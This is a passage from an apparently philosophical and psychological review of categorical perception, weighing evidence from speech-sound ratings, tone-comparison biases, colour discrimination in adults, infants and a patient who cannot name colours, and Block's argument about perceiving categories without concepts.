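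The first and third listeners can't be told apart by their button presses, although only the third hears anything intermediate. This has misled researchers. Young children's labels change more gradually along a series than older children's do, but when McMurray and his co-workers tracked children's eye movements, they found that the younger ones were less sensitive to differences within a category. Their labels changed gradually because their responses were noisier, not because they heard more shades of difference.

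### Ratings on a continuous scale

Psychologists call the line in the last column a visual analogue scale. The listener marks or clicks on a point to show how close the sound was to either end. The method has become popular recently, but it was already in use in 1983, when Dominic Massaro and Michael Cohen asked listeners to rate consonants along a scale. They found that a model with continuous information described the ratings better than a model in which listeners had only discrete categories. In a later chapter on the dispute, Massaro wrote that he found the evidence for categorical speech perception unconvincing.

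The average rating is no more informative than the average of the forced choices, but the spread of the individual ratings is more informative. If a listener rates an ambiguous sound at about the same intermediate point each time, all-or-nothing noise can't explain the intermediate average.

Listeners vary a great deal in how they use the line. Apfelbaum and colleagues describe a study in which adults rated sounds between /da/ and /ta/. Some kept mostly to the two ends, while others used the whole range. When the same people came back about a week later, their use of the line correlated with their earlier use at 0.48. This moderate correlation suggests a lasting trait, but also a lot of variation between sessions. In another study, people who gave more graded ratings also showed larger effects of within-category differences in their eye movements. So the ratings seem to reflect, at least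 in part, how people process speech, and not just a preference for the middle of the line.

More recent work tries to separate the causes. *Modeling Individual Differences in Categorical Perception with a Bayesian Framework* (2025) applies a statistical model to data from 195 people who did both the forced-choice and the scale task with four sets of speech sounds. The model gives each listener one number for how strongly categories warp perception and another for noise. Two people whose labels change equally gradually can therefore get quite different numbers.

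Bidelman, Bernard and Skubic (2025), in *Hearing in categories and speech perception at the "cocktail party"*, used ratings to divide listeners into discrete and continuous groups, then tested how well they followed speech while other people were talking. When they played the competing voices backwards, which makes them less distracting, the continuous listeners benefited more. We would expect the discrete listeners to do better if good perception were simply a matter of hearing in sharp categories. The result doesn't show that graded hearing causes the advantage, since the two groups may have differed in other ways.

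Experience also seems to affect how categorical perception is. Earlier studies had found that listeners' labels change more gradually after they hear more variable pronunciations, but forced choices couldn't show whether their perception had become more graded or their answers just less consistent. *Phonetic Variability Leads to Gradient Speech Perception* (2026) concludes that variability does make perception itself more graded. This fits the warning from Ahissar and colleagues that training can create categories in an experiment. If the speech people have recently heard can make their perception more or less categorical, it is harder to believe that conscious hearing always requires categories.

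### McMurray's critique

In *The myth of categorical perception*, McMurray (2022) argues that categorical perception has influenced cognitive science more than any other finding about speech, though speech researchers know it to be an artefact of the tasks. He says that fifty years of work has refuted the strongest versions and produced "little strong evidence for any form of it". He thinks that the auditory system encodes speech in a largely continuous way, and that listeners keep the fine detail because it makes them more flexible. For example, if someone hears what seems to be "peach" and the rest of the sentence is about sand and waves, remembering that the /p/ was doubtful helps them correct the word to "beach".

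McMurray accepts that people sort speech sounds into phonemes, since they couldn't understand words otherwise, but he rejects the claim that they lose the detail in doing so. The evidence on memory and forced choices supports him, and the eye-tracking results are hard to explain otherwise. He also helped to write the paper by Apfelbaum and colleagues and ran many of the experiments it reviews, so the two papers' conclusions are not independent.

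McMurray's critique weakens the thesis about consciousness less than its title suggests. Apfelbaum and colleagues explicitly use "perception" to mean the earliest stages of auditory processing, whereas Ahissar and colleagues use it to mean a process that ends only when a person reports what she perceives. Ahissar and colleagues could therefore accept everything McMurray says about encoding and still hold that by the time a listener consciously hears a syllable, she hears a /b/ or a /p/.

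In casual listening, speech sounds do seem to fall into categories. Sinauer's *Categorical Perception*, an online demonstration for students, provides seven sounds that run from "ba" to "ga" in equal steps. It says that students will clearly hear the middle sound as "da" and will almost never hear any of the sounds as something in between. The middle of the series is a poor test, since a third category lies there. The sounds between "ba" and "da" are a better test, and most of them do seem to belong to one or the other. But a sound can clearly belong to a category and still be a poor example of it. When experimenters ask listeners how good a /p/ they have just heard, listeners give lower ratings to sounds nearer the boundary, even though they call them all /p/.

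### Is moving a slider a conscious report?

Ahissar and colleagues reply to the rating studies that verbal reports are still categorical. This reply works only if a mark on a line isn't a report in the relevant sense. Their definitions leave out gestures, which more or less rules out such marks too, because setting a slider is much like holding two fingers 3 cm apart.

However, setting a slider has more in common with giving a spoken answer than with the automatic movements that get a person through a narrow gap. Someone who holds two fingers apart to show a friend the size of a coin is communicating, and so is a listener who sets a slider. The listener has understood a question, thought about what she heard and given a deliberate answer, which she could probably defend if challenged ("it was a /b/, but not a very good one"). That makes the information she reports access-conscious in Block's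 sense.

In a simple experiment, listeners could say a number from 0 to 100 instead of moving a slider. Number words are clearly language symbols. If the spoken numbers followed the sound about as smoothly as the slider does, the exclusion would be hard to maintain, because verbal reports wouldn't be limited to a few coarse categories either. The numbers would still be separate values, but a hundred ordered steps are much closer to the traditional view than to a division into two consonants.

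A better objection to the slider is that it may measure confidence. Perhaps the listener always hears a plain /b/ or a plain /p/ but marks the middle of the line when less sure which it was. The instructions ask how much the sound resembles each end, but people don't always follow them closely, and the rating alone doesn't show whether a listener meant "60 per cent like /b/" or "60 per cent sure it was /b/". Ratings of how good an example a sound is have a similar weakness, because a listener may mark a sound down for an odd voice quality unrelated to the phoneme.

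*The discrete perception of continuous speech* models a related idea, that the listener repeatedly samples the sound into discrete categories and that both forced choices and scale ratings come from these samples. Suppose a listener takes ten quick samples of an ambiguous sound, each with a 60 per cent chance of coming out as /b/, and sets a slider to the proportion of /b/s. Her settings will average 60 per cent and will typically fall within about 15 points of it. For a sound with a 95 per cent chance, the typical spread is only about 7 points. Graded answers would then come from ungraded states. The preprint compares the model with continuous alternatives in data from 575 people and three kinds of experiment, and reports that the results confirmed the model's distinctive predictions.

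If this model is right, graded ratings don't prove that the representation is continuous, and some of the evidence in McMurray's favour needs to be re-examined. But the model gives the category-only claim limited support, because a listener who can report that a sound was 60 per cent like /b/ has access to a proportion, which is finer than a category. A defender of the claim would have to say that only the separate samples are conscious, so that an ambiguous syllable sounds like a quick flicker of /b/s and /p/s, but people don't usually describe an unclear consonant that way. The confidence objection has a similar limit, because a degree of confidence is also finer than a category, although it concerns the listener's judgment and not the sound.

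Whether the report claim is true depends almost entirely on whether slider responses count as reports. If they do, the claim is false for listeners who use the whole line consistently, though it might still be true for those who keep to the ends. If they don't, the claim applies only to short verbal labels, where hardly anyone disputed it.

The speech experiments leave the added-category claim largely intact. Every rating scale of this kind has a phoneme at each end, so the listener has to think about categories to answer at all. A mark in the middle shows that the sound belongs to each category to some degree, but it can't show that she heard the sound without any category. The easy discrimination tasks, in which the category boundary has no effect on accuracy, can't show this either, because a person may hear two sounds as /b/ and still notice the difference between them. But one of the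 two standard signs of a category is missing in these tasks. A defender who treats higher accuracy across the boundary as evidence for categories in the ABX task can't ignore the absence of that effect when the memory load is light.

The category-only claim has the least support. In the easiest tasks, listeners detect differences between sounds they would call by the same name, and they deliberately rate such sounds as better or worse examples. Guessing or uncertainty might explain any one of these results, but explaining them all that way is much harder, especially when people do better after being told what to listen for.

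## Comparing tones and vibrations from memory

Listeners have practised naming speech sounds since childhood, so it isn't surprising that categories affect how they hear those sounds. Most people have no names for pitches, which makes pitch a harder test of Ahissar and colleagues' claim.

### Six names and more than a hundred steps

In 1952, the psychologist Irwin Pollack played people one tone at a time and asked them to identify it by a number. His tones ran in equal logarithmic steps from 100 to 8,000 Hz, just over six octaves. Listeners never confused two or three tones, but with five or more they made frequent mistakes. George Miller, in his 1956 paper on the "magical number seven", put the limit at about 2.5 bits, roughly what a listener would convey by identifying six equally likely tones without error. Loudness has a similar limit.

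The same people do far better when they hear two tones in succession and say which is higher. Under good conditions, practised listeners can detect a difference in frequency of a fraction of 1 per cent. With a threshold of 0.3 per cent, a listener could distinguish about 135 steps between 800 and 1,200 Hz alone, whereas each of six names spread over Pollack's range would have to cover about an octave.

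The limit of six names seems to apply to how many labels people can keep apart, wherever the tones lie. A defender of the categorical view might say that the names show what people perceive consciously. But if they corresponded to six fixed zones of pitch, listeners would have only one or two names to use when an experimenter put all the tones in one or two zones. Miller reported that changing the range of frequencies by a factor of about 20 made hardly any difference to the information that listeners conveyed.

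Stewart, Brown and Chater, in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, explain why identification is so poor. In their model, people have no lasting memory of absolute magnitudes. They perceive the difference between the current tone and the previous one, and combine it with the experimenter's feedback on the previous tone. For example, a listener who learns that the last tone was number 3, and hears the next one as slightly higher, guesses 4. Lockhead, in *Absolute Judgments Are Relative*, similarly argues that people judge intensities in relation to contexts and memories, and reinterprets the capacity limit on that basis. If these accounts are right, listeners in Pollack's task weren't matching tones to stored pitch categories.

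Ahissar and colleagues argue that the comparison of two tones is also categorical, although it looks like the best case for analog perception.

### When one of the two stimuli never changes

Their first piece of evidence comes from a 1997 experiment on monkeys by Hernández and colleagues. The monkeys felt two vibrations on the skin, one after the other, and indicated whether the second was faster. In some of the training, the first vibration always had the same rate, so the monkeys learned to judge the second against a fixed boundary at that rate and stopped using the first.

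Suppose the first vibration had always been 20 Hz and the second was now 26 Hz. A monkey would correctly answer "faster". If the experimenters unexpectedly changed the first vibration to 30 Hz, the monkey would still answer "faster", although 26 Hz is slower than 30 Hz. According to Ahissar and colleagues, the neural activity that normally holds the first rate in working memory during the pause also disappeared.

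The monkeys' mistake with the unexpected stimulus is evidence that they had learned a criterion, but not that they perceived the vibrations in categories. An airline clerk can similarly sort suitcases by a 23 kg limit without comparing them with each other, and still see on the scale that one weighs 19.4 kg and another 22.8 kg. The monkeys' answers show where their limit lay, but not what the vibrations felt like on either side of it. If the limit had become a category boundary, the monkeys should also have found it easier to tell apart two rates on opposite sides of 20 Hz than two equally spaced rates above it.

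In *From comparison to classification*, Nahum, Daikhin and colleagues (2010) found the same kind of shortcut in people. Listeners judged which of two tones was higher, while the experimenters varied how one of the tones, the reference, recurred from trial to trial. Listeners did best when the repetition let them avoid comparing the two tones. They then classified the other tone as high or low against an internal reference they had recently formed.

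Recordings of the listeners' electrical brain activity supported this account. A response called the P3, which Nahum and colleagues took as a sign of an implicit decision, followed the non-reference tone on each trial. Ahissar and colleagues point out that when that tone came first, the P3 occurred before the listener had heard the reference or pressed a button. Repeating a tone produced the switch only when the repetition was consistent over time. Nahum and colleagues concluded that the lower, sensory stage did not limit performance.

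This is good evidence that people can decide by classifying, and even that doing so lets them detect smaller differences. It is weaker evidence about how the tones sounded, because the task forced a choice between two answers, as in the labelling of consonants, and the listeners didn't know that they had switched from comparing to classifying. People may be conscious of a tone as "high" without knowing how they reached that judgment, but the experiment doesn't show that "high" was all they heard. The improvement in their thresholds suggests that the brain had very fine information about pitch when it made the decision.

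Ahissar and colleagues infer from the two experiments that explicit comparisons "are always conducted between categories". That seems too strong, because one stimulus in each experiment stayed the same from trial to trial, so the subjects could do well without comparing anything. The harder question is what people do when both stimuli change.

### Judgements pulled towards earlier tones

Raviv, Ahissar and Loewenstein (2012), in *How Recent History Affects Perception*, tested this with 132 people, who each completed two blocks of 80 trials. On every trial the listener heard two 50-millisecond tones, separated by a 950-millisecond pause, and clicked a button to say which was higher. One tone could be anywhere between 800 and 1,200 Hz, and the other was higher or lower by an amount that shrank as the listener succeeded and grew as she failed. A smiling or sad face showed whether her answer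 was right.

The average threshold was 13.6 per cent, far above the fraction of a per cent that practised listeners achieve with a steady reference. The results also had a large asymmetry that the average does not show. The table shows how often listeners answered correctly.

| Position of both tones | Second tone higher | Second tone lower |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 Hz | 88.4% | 61.8% |
| Below 1,000 Hz | 63.2% | 88.2% |

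A general preference for one answer can't explain these figures, because the preferred answer reverses between the rows. Listeners behaved as if they remembered a high first tone as lower than it was, and a low first tone as higher. Psychologists call this contraction bias, and H. L. Hollingworth described it in 1910. In two groups of trials with the same physical difference between the tones, listeners were right 92.2 per cent of the time when the bias helped them and 50.8 per cent, no better than guessing, when it hurt them. The median threshold was 4.1 per cent when the bias helped and 27 per cent when it hurt.

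A simple averaging rule reproduces the effect:

estimate = w × stimulus + (1 − w) × mean

Here w is the weight the listener gives to the tone she has just heard, and the mean summarises earlier tones. Suppose w is 0.8, the mean is 1,000 Hz, and the rule applies only to the first tone, because she has to remember it. If she hears 1,060 and then 1,050 Hz, she remembers the first tone as 1,048 Hz and wrongly says the second was higher. If she hears the same tones in the opposite order, she remembers 1,050 Hz as 1,040, so the gap between the remembered tone and the second tone is 20 Hz instead of 10, which makes the judgement easier.

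Raviv and colleagues proposed a model of this type that uses the logarithm of frequency and adds random noise. The listener stores one number, updates it with the first tone of each trial, and compares the second tone with it. Each update shrinks the contribution of earlier tones, so recent tones count most. With w at 0.8, the first tone of the current trial has a weight of 0.8, the one from the previous trial 0.16, and the one before that 0.032. In the data, the influence of past trials also faded within a few trials.

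The model reproduced the contraction bias about as well as a more elaborate model in which listeners know the whole distribution of tones. Raviv and colleagues then gave 60 new participants blocks in which the bias usually led to the right answer and blocks in which it usually led to the wrong one. The average threshold was 4.3 per cent in the helpful blocks and 14.1 per cent in the harmful ones. The model, fitted only to the helpful blocks, predicted 3.7 and 13.3 per cent. A simulated listener who ignored earlier tones would have had a threshold of 9.1 per cent in the harmful blocks, so participants would have done better there without the bias, but it persisted.

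Ahissar and colleagues cite this study as evidence that listeners consciously perceive a tone as more similar to earlier tones of the same category. But the model contains no categories or boundaries, only one running average. Even if all the tones in the experiment formed a single category, that category couldn't produce an abrupt change in pitch or better discrimination anywhere along the range.

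It isn't clear that the bias changes conscious perception either. Raviv and colleagues attribute the stronger pull on the first tone to noise in encoding it and keeping it in memory. They also cite experiments in which a longer pause between the stimuli, or a distracting task during the pause, increased the bias. Listeners may therefore have heard the first tone accurately, and their memory of it may have shifted afterwards, much as the memory of a consonant fades during the ABX task.

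The averaging account also applies to experiments with a fixed reference, where Nahum and colleagues found that listeners classified tones. *Contradictory Behavioral Biases Result from the Influence of Past Stimuli on Perception* (Raviv, Lieder and colleagues, 2014) compared two versions of the task. Listeners did better in one version when the reference came first, but in the other, where the reference was always the lower tone, they did better when it came second. Bias toward past tones explained both results, qualitatively and quantitatively.

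This is roughly because the first tone drifts in memory towards the average of past tones. If the other tone is sometimes higher and sometimes lower than a 1,000 Hz reference, that average is near 1,000 Hz. A reference that comes first then stays where it is, while any other first tone moves towards the reference and becomes harder to tell from it. If the other tone is always higher, the average lies above 1,000 Hz, and a reference that comes first drifts up towards the tone that follows. A higher tone that comes first may stay almost as easy to tell from the reference, because the large differences in the early trials keep the average high. So a graded process can explain some of the effects of repeating a tone, but not the early P3.

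### Averaging with one mean and with two

Contraction towards one mean makes tones seem more alike, but it doesn't create a boundary. With two means, the averaging rule can produce results that look much more like categorical perception.

Suppose a listener has learned two groups of tones, centred on 900 and 1,100 Hz, and still gives the current tone a weight of 0.8. The table shows two pairs of tones, with the tones in each pair 20 Hz apart. In the third column, she uses only the mean of the group nearer to the tone. In the last column, she uses both means, weighted by the probability that the tone belongs to each group.

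| Tones played | One mean at 1,000 Hz | Nearer of two means | Both means, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 990 and 1,010 Hz | 992 and 1,008 (gap 16) | 972 and 1,028 (gap 56) | 983 and 1,017 (gap 34) |
| 1,040 and 1,060 Hz | 1,032 and 1,048 (gap 16) | 1,052 and 1,068 (gap 16) | 1,051 and 1,068 (gap 17) |

With one mean, both gaps shrink by the same amount, while with two means, the gap across the midpoint grows and the gap within the upper group shrinks. This is the compression and stretching that Ahissar and colleagues describe. But the tones at 1,040 and 1,060 Hz still produce different estimates, in the right order, so the listener hasn't replaced them with a single value for "high".

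The nearer-mean rule does leave a gap between estimates. A tone just below 1,000 Hz becomes 980 Hz and a tone just above it becomes 1,020 Hz, so no estimate falls between the two. Someone might reasonably call that a partly digital representation. The gap disappears in the last column, which follows the fuller model that *The Influence of Categories on Perception* (Feldman, Griffiths and Morgan, 2009) developed for speech.

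Feldman and colleagues wanted to explain the perceptual magnet effect, in which listeners find vowels harder to tell apart near a typical example of the vowel. In their statistical model, the sound that reaches the listener is noisy, so she does best to combine it with her knowledge of the categories it might have come from. This biases her perception towards the category means.

In the tone example, assume the noise has a standard deviation of 20 Hz, the tones within each group have a standard deviation of 40 Hz, and the two groups are equally common. The best weight for the current tone is then 40² / (40² + 20²), or 0.8. A tone heard at 990 Hz has a 27 per cent chance of belonging to the upper group, so its estimate moves towards a weighted average of the two group means, about 954 Hz, and ends at 983 Hz. As the tone rises past 1,000 Hz, this average changes quickly but smoothly, and the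 estimate passes through every value on the way.

A wider gap between estimates doesn't necessarily make the tones easier to tell apart. If the listener converts both tones by the same rule, and the rule preserves their order, it won't change her answers about which is higher. Near the boundary, the rule stretches the noise along with the difference between the tones. Discrimination improves there only if more noise enters after the conversion, for example while she remembers the first tone, or if she calls two tones different only when their estimates are at least a certain distance apart. Noise added in memory would help to explain why category effects in speech are larger in tasks that rely more on memory.

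So an experimenter could find both marks of categorical perception in a listener whose percepts vary continuously. The result would refute the view that categories play no part in hearing, but it wouldn't support the category-only claim. It wouldn't quite establish the added-category claim either, because the estimate of 1,051 Hz depends on the categories but is still only a frequency. A defender of that claim would need to show that the listener also hears the tone as belonging to the upper group, not just that the group affects how high the tone sounds.

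### Evidence for categories of pitch

Listeners seem to learn more about past tones than just their average. Lieder, Adam and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual bias reveals slow updating in autism and fast forgetting in dyslexia*, found that typical participants gave too much weight to recent stimuli but also used the detailed distribution of stimuli, learned over a longer period. An earlier conference abstract, *Modelling the dynamics of integrating context into perception*, reports the same combination in a simple auditory task.

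This makes categories of pitch more plausible. Someone who has heard many tones near 900 Hz, many near 1,100 Hz and few in between may come to hear new tones much as the two-mean model implies. But a listener can know a distribution in detail without dividing it into categories. If the tones are evenly spread, or bunch around one frequency, there is no natural place for a boundary between categories.

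Ahissar and colleagues think that category boundaries move as the listener hears more tones, so that each category carries a similar amount of information. Where tones are common, the categories become narrow, and a small change in frequency is enough to change the listener's report. This makes sensible use of a limited number of labels, but it fits awkwardly with their definition of a digital signal, whose permitted values are fixed in advance. They could answer that a boundary only has to stay fixed for the few hundred milliseconds that a percept lasts, but then pitch categories would be much more temporary than the phonemes /d/ and /t/.

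Research on dyslexia indirectly tests whether tracking past tones and forming categories depend on the same process. Karen Banai and Merav Ahissar proposed in 2018 that people with dyslexia have trouble with speech categories because they are less sensitive to the statistics of the sounds they hear. Lieder and colleagues found that people with dyslexia gave less weight to earlier stimuli, which fits the proposal. In *Reduced Learning of Sound Categories in Dyslexia*, Gertsovski and Ahissar imaged people's brains during tone comparisons with and without a repeated reference, and linked weaker learning in dyslexia to weaker adaptation in the auditory cortex.

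However, Gabay and Holt (2018) concluded that short-term adaptation to sound statistics is unimpaired in developmental dyslexia, so the link remains uncertain. Even a firm link would show only that people use the statistics of past sounds to build categories. Gertsovski and Ahissar treat improvement with a repeated reference as learning a sound category, but a listener could also improve by learning a criterion, as the monkeys did.

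The idea that people always compare categories faces a further difficulty, which Ahissar and colleagues partly acknowledge. They leave open how the brain encodes that one category is "larger" than another, but suggest that it represents the relevant relations explicitly. Pitch categories that the brain keeps in order would be like the stepping clock, discrete but still analog in the mirroring sense.

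The categories would also have to be narrow. If people could compare only categories, they could not say which of two tones in the same category was higher. The untrained listeners in the study by Raviv and colleagues had a threshold of about 4 per cent when the bias was in their favour, which gives ten steps between 800 and 1,200 Hz. They would therefore have needed about ten ordered categories for little more than half an octave, after only a few minutes of listening. Yet people can reliably name only about six tones over the whole range. Practised listeners would need more than a hundred categories, and the categorical view would then differ little from the traditional one.

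Experimenters could look for coarser categories by playing tones spread evenly over a range and measuring discrimination at many points along it. The averaging model with one mean predicts a pull towards the middle but no point at which neighbouring tones suddenly become easier to tell apart. If discrimination peaked at one frequency, and the peak stayed there when the experimenters changed the order of the tones and the length of the pause, that would be good evidence of a category boundary. The results of Raviv and colleagues can be explained without such a boundary.

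## Colour categories in adults, infants and a patient who cannot name colours

Unlike pitches, colours have names that nearly everyone knows. A boundary between blue and green could therefore come from the visual system, from vocabulary, or from the way people think about colours they have already seen. If it comes only from vocabulary or thought, we can learn little from it about how colours look.

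### The Russian blues

English speakers call both a pale sky and a navy coat blue. Russian has no single word for both, so speakers have to choose between *goluboy* (light blue) and *siniy* (dark blue). In *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination* (2007), Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues asked whether this difference between the languages affects how well people discriminate blues. Participants saw one blue square above two others and pressed a key to show which of the lower squares matched it exactly. All three squares stayed on the screen until they answered, so they had much less to remember than listeners in the ABX task.

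The squares came from a series of 20 blues. Each participant later sorted the series into two groups, which gave the researchers a boundary for that person. The English speakers, who sorted the squares into "light blue" and "dark blue", put the boundary in almost the same place as the Russian speakers. In some blocks, participants also had to remember an eight-digit number or a pattern of shaded squares. The table gives average response times for the harder trials, in which the wrong square was only two steps from the right one.

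| Second task | Russian speakers: across the boundary | Russian speakers: within a category | English speakers: across the boundary | English speakers: within a category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,164 ms | 1,288 ms | 900 ms | 914 ms |
| Remembering a pattern | 1,162 ms | 1,270 ms | 911 ms | 922 ms |
| Rehearsing digits | 1,325 ms | 1,260 ms | 952 ms | 955 ms |

With no second task, the Russian speakers were about an eighth of a second faster across the boundary, while the English speakers showed no reliable difference. Rehearsing digits removed the Russian speakers' advantage, but remembering a pattern did not. Winawer and colleagues concluded that the words influence the decision while people are making it. If years of speaking Russian had permanently changed the visual system, rehearsing digits shouldn't have removed the effect. The experiment can't show whether the words feed back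 into visual areas or affect only a later decision.

The Russian speakers were also only faster, not more accurate. With no second task, they chose correctly on 87 per cent of the harder trials across the boundary and 93 per cent of those within a category. Better discrimination across the boundary should have produced the opposite pattern. Further analyses suggested that a trade-off between speed and accuracy didn't explain the difference between the two language groups, but the result still falls short of the standard definition of categorical perception.

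The finding has also proved hard to repeat. *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination* (Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes, 2020) used 15 of the 20 blues and showed each pair 40 times, compared with four times in the original study. The 17 Russian speakers tested in Aberdeen were no faster across the boundary, and neither were the 20 tested in Moscow with darker versions of the same blues. Most of the Aberdeen group had also grown up speaking a Baltic language, but this was not true of the Moscow group.

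Martinovic and colleagues suspect that the original advantage came from the darkest blues. On a light background, two dark blues can be much harder to tell apart than two light ones, even if the steps are equal in a standard colour space. Winawer and colleagues compared three pairs at the boundary with three pairs on each side of it. Suppose that slow responders take 1,400 ms on the three darkest pairs and 1,150 ms on all the others. They would then average 1,275 ms within categories and 1,150 ms across the boundary, a difference of 125 ms with no category effect. This explanation may be incomplete, because it doesn't easily account for why rehearsing digits would remove such a difference when remembering a pattern didn't.

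The Russian speakers in Aberdeen did switch labels more sharply along the series than the English speakers. But in Moscow, the boundary depended on the mix of colours shown. Against a white background, people who saw more dark blues than light ones called more of the medium blues *goluboy*. Ahissar and colleagues expect this kind of shift because they think categories narrow where stimuli are common. The boundary between *goluboy* and green did not move, so not every colour boundary is this flexible.

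### Thresholds around the hue circle

Researchers can avoid the problem of unequal steps by measuring the threshold, the smallest difference people can see, at each point in a range. Christoph Witzel and Karl Gegenfurtner did this in *Categorical sensitivity to color differences* (2013), using a circle of hues of equal lightness. If categories shape our sensitivity to colour, the threshold should dip at every category border.

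The threshold dipped at only two category borders, those between orange and pink and between blue and green. Both dips lay along the axes on which the early visual system compares signals from the three types of cone cell in the eye, so they may have nothing to do with categories. When Witzel and Gegenfurtner used darker colours, the category borders moved substantially but the thresholds didn't move with them. These results are a serious problem for older studies of categorical colour perception, many of which tested only the border between blue and green.

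Some evidence favours the category-only claim. Witzel and Gegenfurtner (2018), in *Are red, yellow, green, and blue perceptual categories?*, found thresholds that partly fitted a scheme with pure red, yellow, green and blue at the centres of the categories and mixed hues at the borders. *Color categories and color appearance* describes an experiment by Mullen and Kulikowski, who used colours so weak that people could barely detect them. The spectrum divided into four regions, and observers could tell two of these weak colours apart only if they came from different regions. This is close to what the category-only claim predicts, but with stronger colours people see many differences within each region.

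Categories seem to matter more when the differences between colours are larger. *Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects* reports that, for differences well above threshold, sensitivity peaks at many category borders, though not at the border between purple and pink. Witzel's *Category effects on colour discrimination* sums up a long series of experiments, which found robust effects only when untrained people had to answer quickly. Witzel and Gegenfurtner think that such people attend to the difference between the colour words. *Color categories only affect post-perceptual processes* (He, Witzel and colleagues, 2014) describes brain responses to colours that differed by the same number of just-noticeable differences. The categories affected only the later responses.

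So when experimenters measure thresholds directly, most colour borders lack one of the two standard marks of categorical perception, better discrimination across the border. This mark was also missing for speech sounds in the easiest discrimination tasks. Adults may still see a category along with the shade, but better discrimination is no longer good evidence that they do.

### Five hue categories in babies

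A four-month-old baby can't silently name a colour, so any colour categories it has must come from something other than vocabulary. Skelton, Catchpole and colleagues (2017), in *Biological origins of color categorization*, looked for such categories in babies aged 4 to 6 months. According to Science News' *Babies categorize colors the same way adults do*, 179 babies took part. The researchers repeatedly showed each baby two squares of the same hue, then changed one square to a new hue. If the baby looked longer at the new hue, they took this as a sign that the baby recognised it as new.

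The study used 14 hues of the same lightness and showed each of 13 pairs to a different group of babies, according to *Infants look longer at colours that adults like*, a reanalysis of the data. The babies preferred the new hue in some pairs and showed no preference in others. Their responses divided the hues into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The distance between two hues in a standard colour space did not predict whether babies would prefer the new one.

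Skelton and colleagues compared these groups with the colour words of 110 non-industrialised languages and found that the babies' categories were organised around hues that are often central to adult categories. The match was imperfect, since the babies distinguished blue from green, for example, while many languages use one word for both. Some of the babies' category boundaries also lined up with the axes of early colour vision, and Maule and Franklin (2019) propose the mechanisms of early colour vision as a possible neural basis for the categories in *Color categorization in infants*.

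Brain measurements suggest that the visual system is involved too. Kuriki, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Cortical Representation of Color Categories in Prelingual Infants*, showed babies of 5 to 7 months a colour that alternated either between green and blue or between two greens. Activity in regions towards the back and side of the brain increased more when the colour alternated between green and blue. But the researchers matched the two colour differences using a standard colour space, so the differences may not have looked equally large to a baby.

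Babies who show no preference for a new hue may still see the difference. They can often distinguish the same two hues when one is a patch on a background of the other. The evidence from babies therefore supports the category-only claim no better than the evidence from adults does.

### A man who could sort colours but not name them

*Color Categorization Independent of Color Naming* (Siuda-Krzywicka, Witzel and colleagues, 2019) describes RDS, a man who had assessed car paint for an insurance company before a stroke. Afterwards he could still name objects, famous faces, and black, white and grey, but he had great difficulty naming other colours. Sometimes he worked out the answer indirectly, for instance by reasoning that a sample was the colour of blood and must therefore be red.

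He still knew what colours things are. When the researchers named 20 objects with typical colours, he gave the right colour for 16 of them, including pink for a flamingo. But he could not name a colour in front of him, and the scans described in *Color Categorization Independent of Color Naming* suggest this was because the stroke had damaged colour areas on the left side of his brain and cut off the matching areas on the right from the language system.

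To test his categories without words, the researchers showed him pairs of circles, each with one colour in the top half and another in the bottom half. He had to choose the circle whose two colours belonged to the same category. He scored at the low end of the normal range, and whether he could name a colour did not predict whether he could categorise it.

This is good evidence that sorting colours does not require naming them at the time. Language may still have helped form the categories, since RDS had used colour words for decades. The result also doesn't show that he saw the categories. If two greens look more alike than a green and a blue that are the same distance apart, he could have passed the test by choosing the circle whose halves looked more alike.

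### Block's argument from infants

Ned Block thinks that people do see colour categories, and that they can do so without colour concepts. Block (2023), in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, uses "concept" for a representation that plays a part in thought and reasoning. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Babies of about 6 to 11 months perceive colour categories.
2. Babies of this age do not normally use colour to track objects or form expectations about them, so they do not normally apply colour concepts.
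3. So they perceive colour categories without applying concepts of them.

Block supports the first premise with studies like Skelton's and an eye-movement experiment by Franklin and colleagues, who showed four-month-olds a coloured patch on a background. The babies looked towards the patch faster when it and the background came from different colour categories. Block regards better discrimination across a boundary as a sign that the visual system represents the category itself. He also appeals to the look of a rainbow, where points within one band differ slightly in shade yet appear to have the same colour.

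The second premise rests mainly on experiments in which an object changes while it is out of sight. In a study by Teresa Wilcox, an object passed behind a screen too narrow to hide two objects. At four and a half months, babies looked longer if a ball went behind the screen and a box came out. Until eleven and a half months, they did not look longer when a red ball went behind it and a green one came out.

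Tremoulet, Leslie and Hall found a similar contrast in 12-month-old babies. The babies saw a disc come out from behind a screen and go back, and then a triangle do the same. They looked longer if the screen then rose to show two objects of the same shape. When the objects differed only in colour, the babies showed no such surprise. Since they had to remember the first object for about four seconds while watching the second, Block thinks they were using working memory, which he connects with reasoning.

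Older children also find colour hard to think about. In a 1980 study by Mabel Rice, most two- and three-year-olds who knew no colour words needed more than 1,000 trials over several weeks to learn the difference between "red" and "green". Charles Darwin suspected that his children were colour-blind, because they could name all common objects but not colours.

Babies can learn to use colour earlier than they normally do. Wilcox showed some babies someone pouring salt with a red cup and pounding a peg with a green one. After three rounds, babies of seven and a half months looked longer when a red ball turned green. Block therefore says only that babies do not *normally* apply colour concepts. In his view, the training may have created something like a concept, or led them to notice a property they would otherwise have ignored.

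### Total and Weak Conceptualism

Conceptualists hold that at least some perceptual representations are partly made of the concepts used in thought. In *Perceptual Categorization and Perceptual Concepts*, the philosopher E. J. Green distinguishes two versions of this view. Total Conceptualists, who hold one of them, think we need a concept of every property we perceive. They have trouble explaining how we see exact shades, because we can see far more shades than we have concepts for.

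Weak Conceptualists hold that perception requires concepts only for the categories it represents explicitly. On their view, a person needs the concept of a dog to see something *as a dog*, but may not need concepts to see its exact shape or the texture of its coat. They can therefore accept that people see shades for which they have no concepts. But a baby who explicitly perceives green without the concept of green would be a counterexample to their view too, so they cannot accept Block's conclusion.

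Green does not defend Total Conceptualism, but he thinks that Weak Conceptualism survives, because neither of Block's premises is secure.

### Do the babies see categories?

In Skelton's experiment, the babies compared a new hue with one they remembered, so the categories may belong to their memory rather than their perception. Skelton and colleagues describe their results as evidence about recognition memory. Block replies that two kinds of very brief visual memory, which do not depend on thought, would be enough for the task. But he also says that one lasts a fraction of a second and that the next thing seen easily overwrites the other, so it is not obvious that either could hold a hue from one trial to the next.

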